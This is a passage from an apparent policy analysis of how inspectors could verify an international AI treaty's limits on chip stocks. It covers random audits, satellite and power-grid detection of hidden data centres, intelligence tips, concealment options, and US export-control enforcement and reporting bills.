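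The inspection that would narrow the range most is a random audit outside China, of the kind CNAS proposed in 2023. Suppose that buyers outside China have registered chips worth 10 million H100e (a round number for illustration). The range then means that between 2.9% and 16% are missing. If inspectors checked 1,000 chips, chosen at random in proportion to their computing power, and couldn't find 66 of them, the 95% range would be

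6.6% ± 1.96 × √(0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 5.1% to 8.1%

or 510,000 to 810,000 H100e. The top of the range would be 1.6 times the bottom, instead of 5.5 times. This needs no tip and no access to China, though owners in other countries would have to cooperate. It would also count chips that went missing for other reasons, such as diversion to Russia. It wouldn't help with Huawei's Ascends, for which inspectors would need production records from SMIC and the memory makers.

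A challenge inspection in China could prove the declaration false, but it would do little to narrow the range. If inspectors found 10,000 undeclared H100e in a warehouse, that would disprove the declaration whatever the total was, but it would account for less than 1% of the 1.31 million. The serial numbers could also lead inspectors back to the seller and the rest of the order. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia's auditors couldn't find roughly 50,000 chips. Matching the serial number of a chip in a Chinese data centre to one of those would be better evidence than anything either side has published.

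### How to find the building

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, mainly by their large cooling plants. By contrast, a cluster of 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test they cite, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out if its owner is trying to hide it.

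Recognising a data centre in a satellite image is also easier than knowing where to look. Epoch AI maps data centres in the United States using satellite images and public records. It warns that it can miss sites below 100 megawatts that no news report or database mentions, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Most owners of such sites presumably aren't trying to hide them.

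Electricity use can shorten the list of places to look. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers how someone might hide 20,000 H100s in the United States. The chips would draw about 32 megawatts, and Parshall assumes this load would stand out unless the host site used at least five times as much. About 50 American industrial sites use that much power, including refineries, steel mills and chip factories.

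If one of 50 such sites hid the chips and inspectors had no other clue, a year's quota of 20 inspections would have a 40% chance of finding them. A reliable tip that cut the list to five sites would let them finish in five visits. The agency could provide this tip without knowing how many chips the country owned. China's full list would probably be longer, because it has more heavy industry. Grid data would also miss some sites, since about half of the large American ones generate their own power. For smaller clusters, Parshall finds that in many scenarios inspectors would need to make around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as American workplace safety inspectors make. No treaty is likely to allow that, so inspectors would depend heavily on tips to find small clusters.

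### How much of the evidence was public

Much of the evidence that settled arguments in the six cases was available to anyone. TechInsights bought the phones and laptops it examined, C4ADS read Chinese procurement notices, and Nvidia disclosed its licensed sales to China in its quarterly reports. In December 2025, John Moolenaar wrote that "available evidence" suggested Huawei's flagship AI chip had been made in Taiwan and South Korea (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2025). TechInsights had published its findings on that point two months earlier.

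For products that China sells, then, a state with good spies may have little advantage over an inspectorate that can pay for teardowns. Inspectors should also check whether a tip, even a classified one, rests on press reports and think-tank estimates they have already read, because such a tip adds no new evidence.

The public record is a limited guide, though. Anyone can now read the Supermicro indictment, but prosecutors built the case with legal powers that a think tank doesn't have. Analysts also can't study a hidden data centre by buying it and taking it apart, as they can with a chip.

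### The case for trusting secret intelligence

The strongest precedent for intelligence tips comes from nuclear inspections. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. According to Scher and colleagues, states gave the IAEA satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and intelligence led the agency to demand a special inspection over North Korea's undeclared plutonium.

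Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement. Its main advantage is that it can work without the accused country's help, but the main drawback is that other countries find it hard to check. Baker and colleagues would leave the spying to states, because an international body with its own spies would create new risks for everyone. Smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

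An American official who gives Congress a poor estimate in public may have a better one that is classified. Disclosing it could expose an informant or reveal what a satellite can see. Agencies usually share intelligence on the condition that the recipient won't pass it on without permission.

The draft treaty handles intelligence tips badly. It contains a promise to protect confidential information, but it also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives. Taken literally, this requirement would send an American tip about a Chinese site to Beijing. China would also sit on the Executive Council, which has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so it could veto the inspection or start moving chips before the 24-hour deadline began. A veto would still be informative, since Baker and colleagues point out that other countries could treat a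 refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

Secrecy matters less when inspectors can check a claim. The agency can give them an address without explaining how it got it, and the inspection then provides evidence that everyone can see, though even an address can be dangerous to share if only a few people know it. Outsiders can judge a national total only by its method, which the agency wants to hide. Inspectors who receive a secret total have no good reason to trust it more than a public one. American agencies had plenty of secret evidence about Iraq's weapons programmes in 2002 and still reached the wrong conclusions.

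States could also abuse the system by sending inspectors to a rival's sensitive sites, or by wasting the yearly quota on bad tips. Under the draft, both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, who may report only what is relevant to the treaty. Recording how often each state's tips were right would further deter abuse.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical intelligence collection cheap and widely accessible while flooding the world with disinformation, and that human sources will therefore matter more. If so, a strong intelligence service's remaining advantage will lie in evidence from human sources, which is the riskiest kind to share with inspectors.

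### Concealment as a response to pressure

After the chip association's 2024 warning to insiders, future estimates of Chinese production may have to rely on less information. The Chinese government has also become harder to follow. China created a powerful Communist Party commission for science and technology in March 2023, but state media did not reveal who led it until June 2024, American Affairs reports.

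American export controls give Chinese companies good reason to hide their suppliers, so secrecy is weak evidence of a breach. A company that declared smuggled chips under a treaty would expose the people who sold them. Scher and colleagues propose paying owners who hand over their chips or move them to monitored sites. This would probably work better with a promise not to punish anyone for how they got the chips. The draft treaty also forbids members to deliberately hide things from one another's satellites. Scher and colleagues want agencies to locate the large clusters before the treaty takes effect, which makes sense because cheats will have more to hide afterwards.

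A determined government could hide a large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that operating a cluster of 100,000 H100e on the seabed would be possible but very difficult, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. A mine or an artificial cavern would be easier to maintain, and the builders could pass off the construction as mining.

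Hiding a site from satellites usually means involving more people. Baker and colleagues note that a government that wanted an underwater data centre might have to hire one of the few companies that have built one, and any of its employees could reveal the project. The project would also have to pay for chips and equipment, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that agencies look for those payments. Bans on AI research would be harder to verify than limits on chips, since a small research team may need very little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including a group aimed at covert projects.

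Inspectors would also have to check that the servers they find are what they appear to be, by reading serial numbers and testing some of the chips. Counting boxes isn't enough, given the alleged replica servers in the Supermicro case.

### What the United States can check now

In the United States, BIS does much of the work of turning suspicions about chips into claims that can be checked. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told the House foreign affairs committee in July 2026 that the bureau's enforcement unit had 299 positions and 25 officials stationed abroad. He called its resources "spread too thin" and said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The budget he was defending would only about double the unit's size, to 669 positions with 65 officials abroad, and raise its funding from $122 million to $301 million.

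If each of the 25 officials abroad visited one site a week for 50 weeks, they would make 1,250 visits a year. That is close to the number of checks in the audit example above, though one visit could cover many chips. But these officials enforce export controls on everything from aircraft parts to software, and Kessler said the unit already had more leads than it could handle.

Some of the most useful records may already exist. In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked BIS for the quarterly reports that chip factories file and the forms they use to vet customers. Such records can connect a particular order to a particular customer, which an estimate of China's total stock can't do. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found clear evidence that companies tied to China's military industry had gained access to restricted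 computing power through a lapse in the controls (FDD 2026). Without order-level detail, it called the breach "likely significant" but had to ask Congress to investigate how large it was.

Congress may require the Commerce Department to publish some totals. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *America Needs a "China Tech Power Report" To Fight the New Cold War* that both sides of the export debate need a shared set of facts. In November 2025, James Moylan, Eugene Vindman and Bill Huizenga introduced a bill in the U.S. House for a yearly report on Chinese AI. Huizenga had earlier asked Kessler what his 200,000 covered. Moylan offered a version of the bill as an amendment in June 2026, and Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced a Senate bill, the *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), that August.

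Moylan's text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would require four annual reports, written in consultation with the director of national intelligence and other agency heads. The reports would cover SMIC's monthly capacity and yields, the number of AI chips diverted to China, and the share of China's computing power they provide. The department could put much of this in a classified annex, but it would have to publish the number of AI chips that leading Chinese entities produced in the previous year and a forecast for the next.

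The wording leaves some of the old confusions unresolved. The unit counted is "integrated circuits", which could mean dies or finished chips. It's unclear whether an Ascend built around a Taiwanese die counts as produced by a Chinese company. The department must name the chip factories in its public forecast but not in its public count for the previous year. It also doesn't have to publish the estimate of diverted chips, where the public evidence is weakest.

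A yearly forecast would be easier to score than anything Commerce officials have told Congress so far, because each forecast could be compared with the next year's count. However, the same department would produce both.
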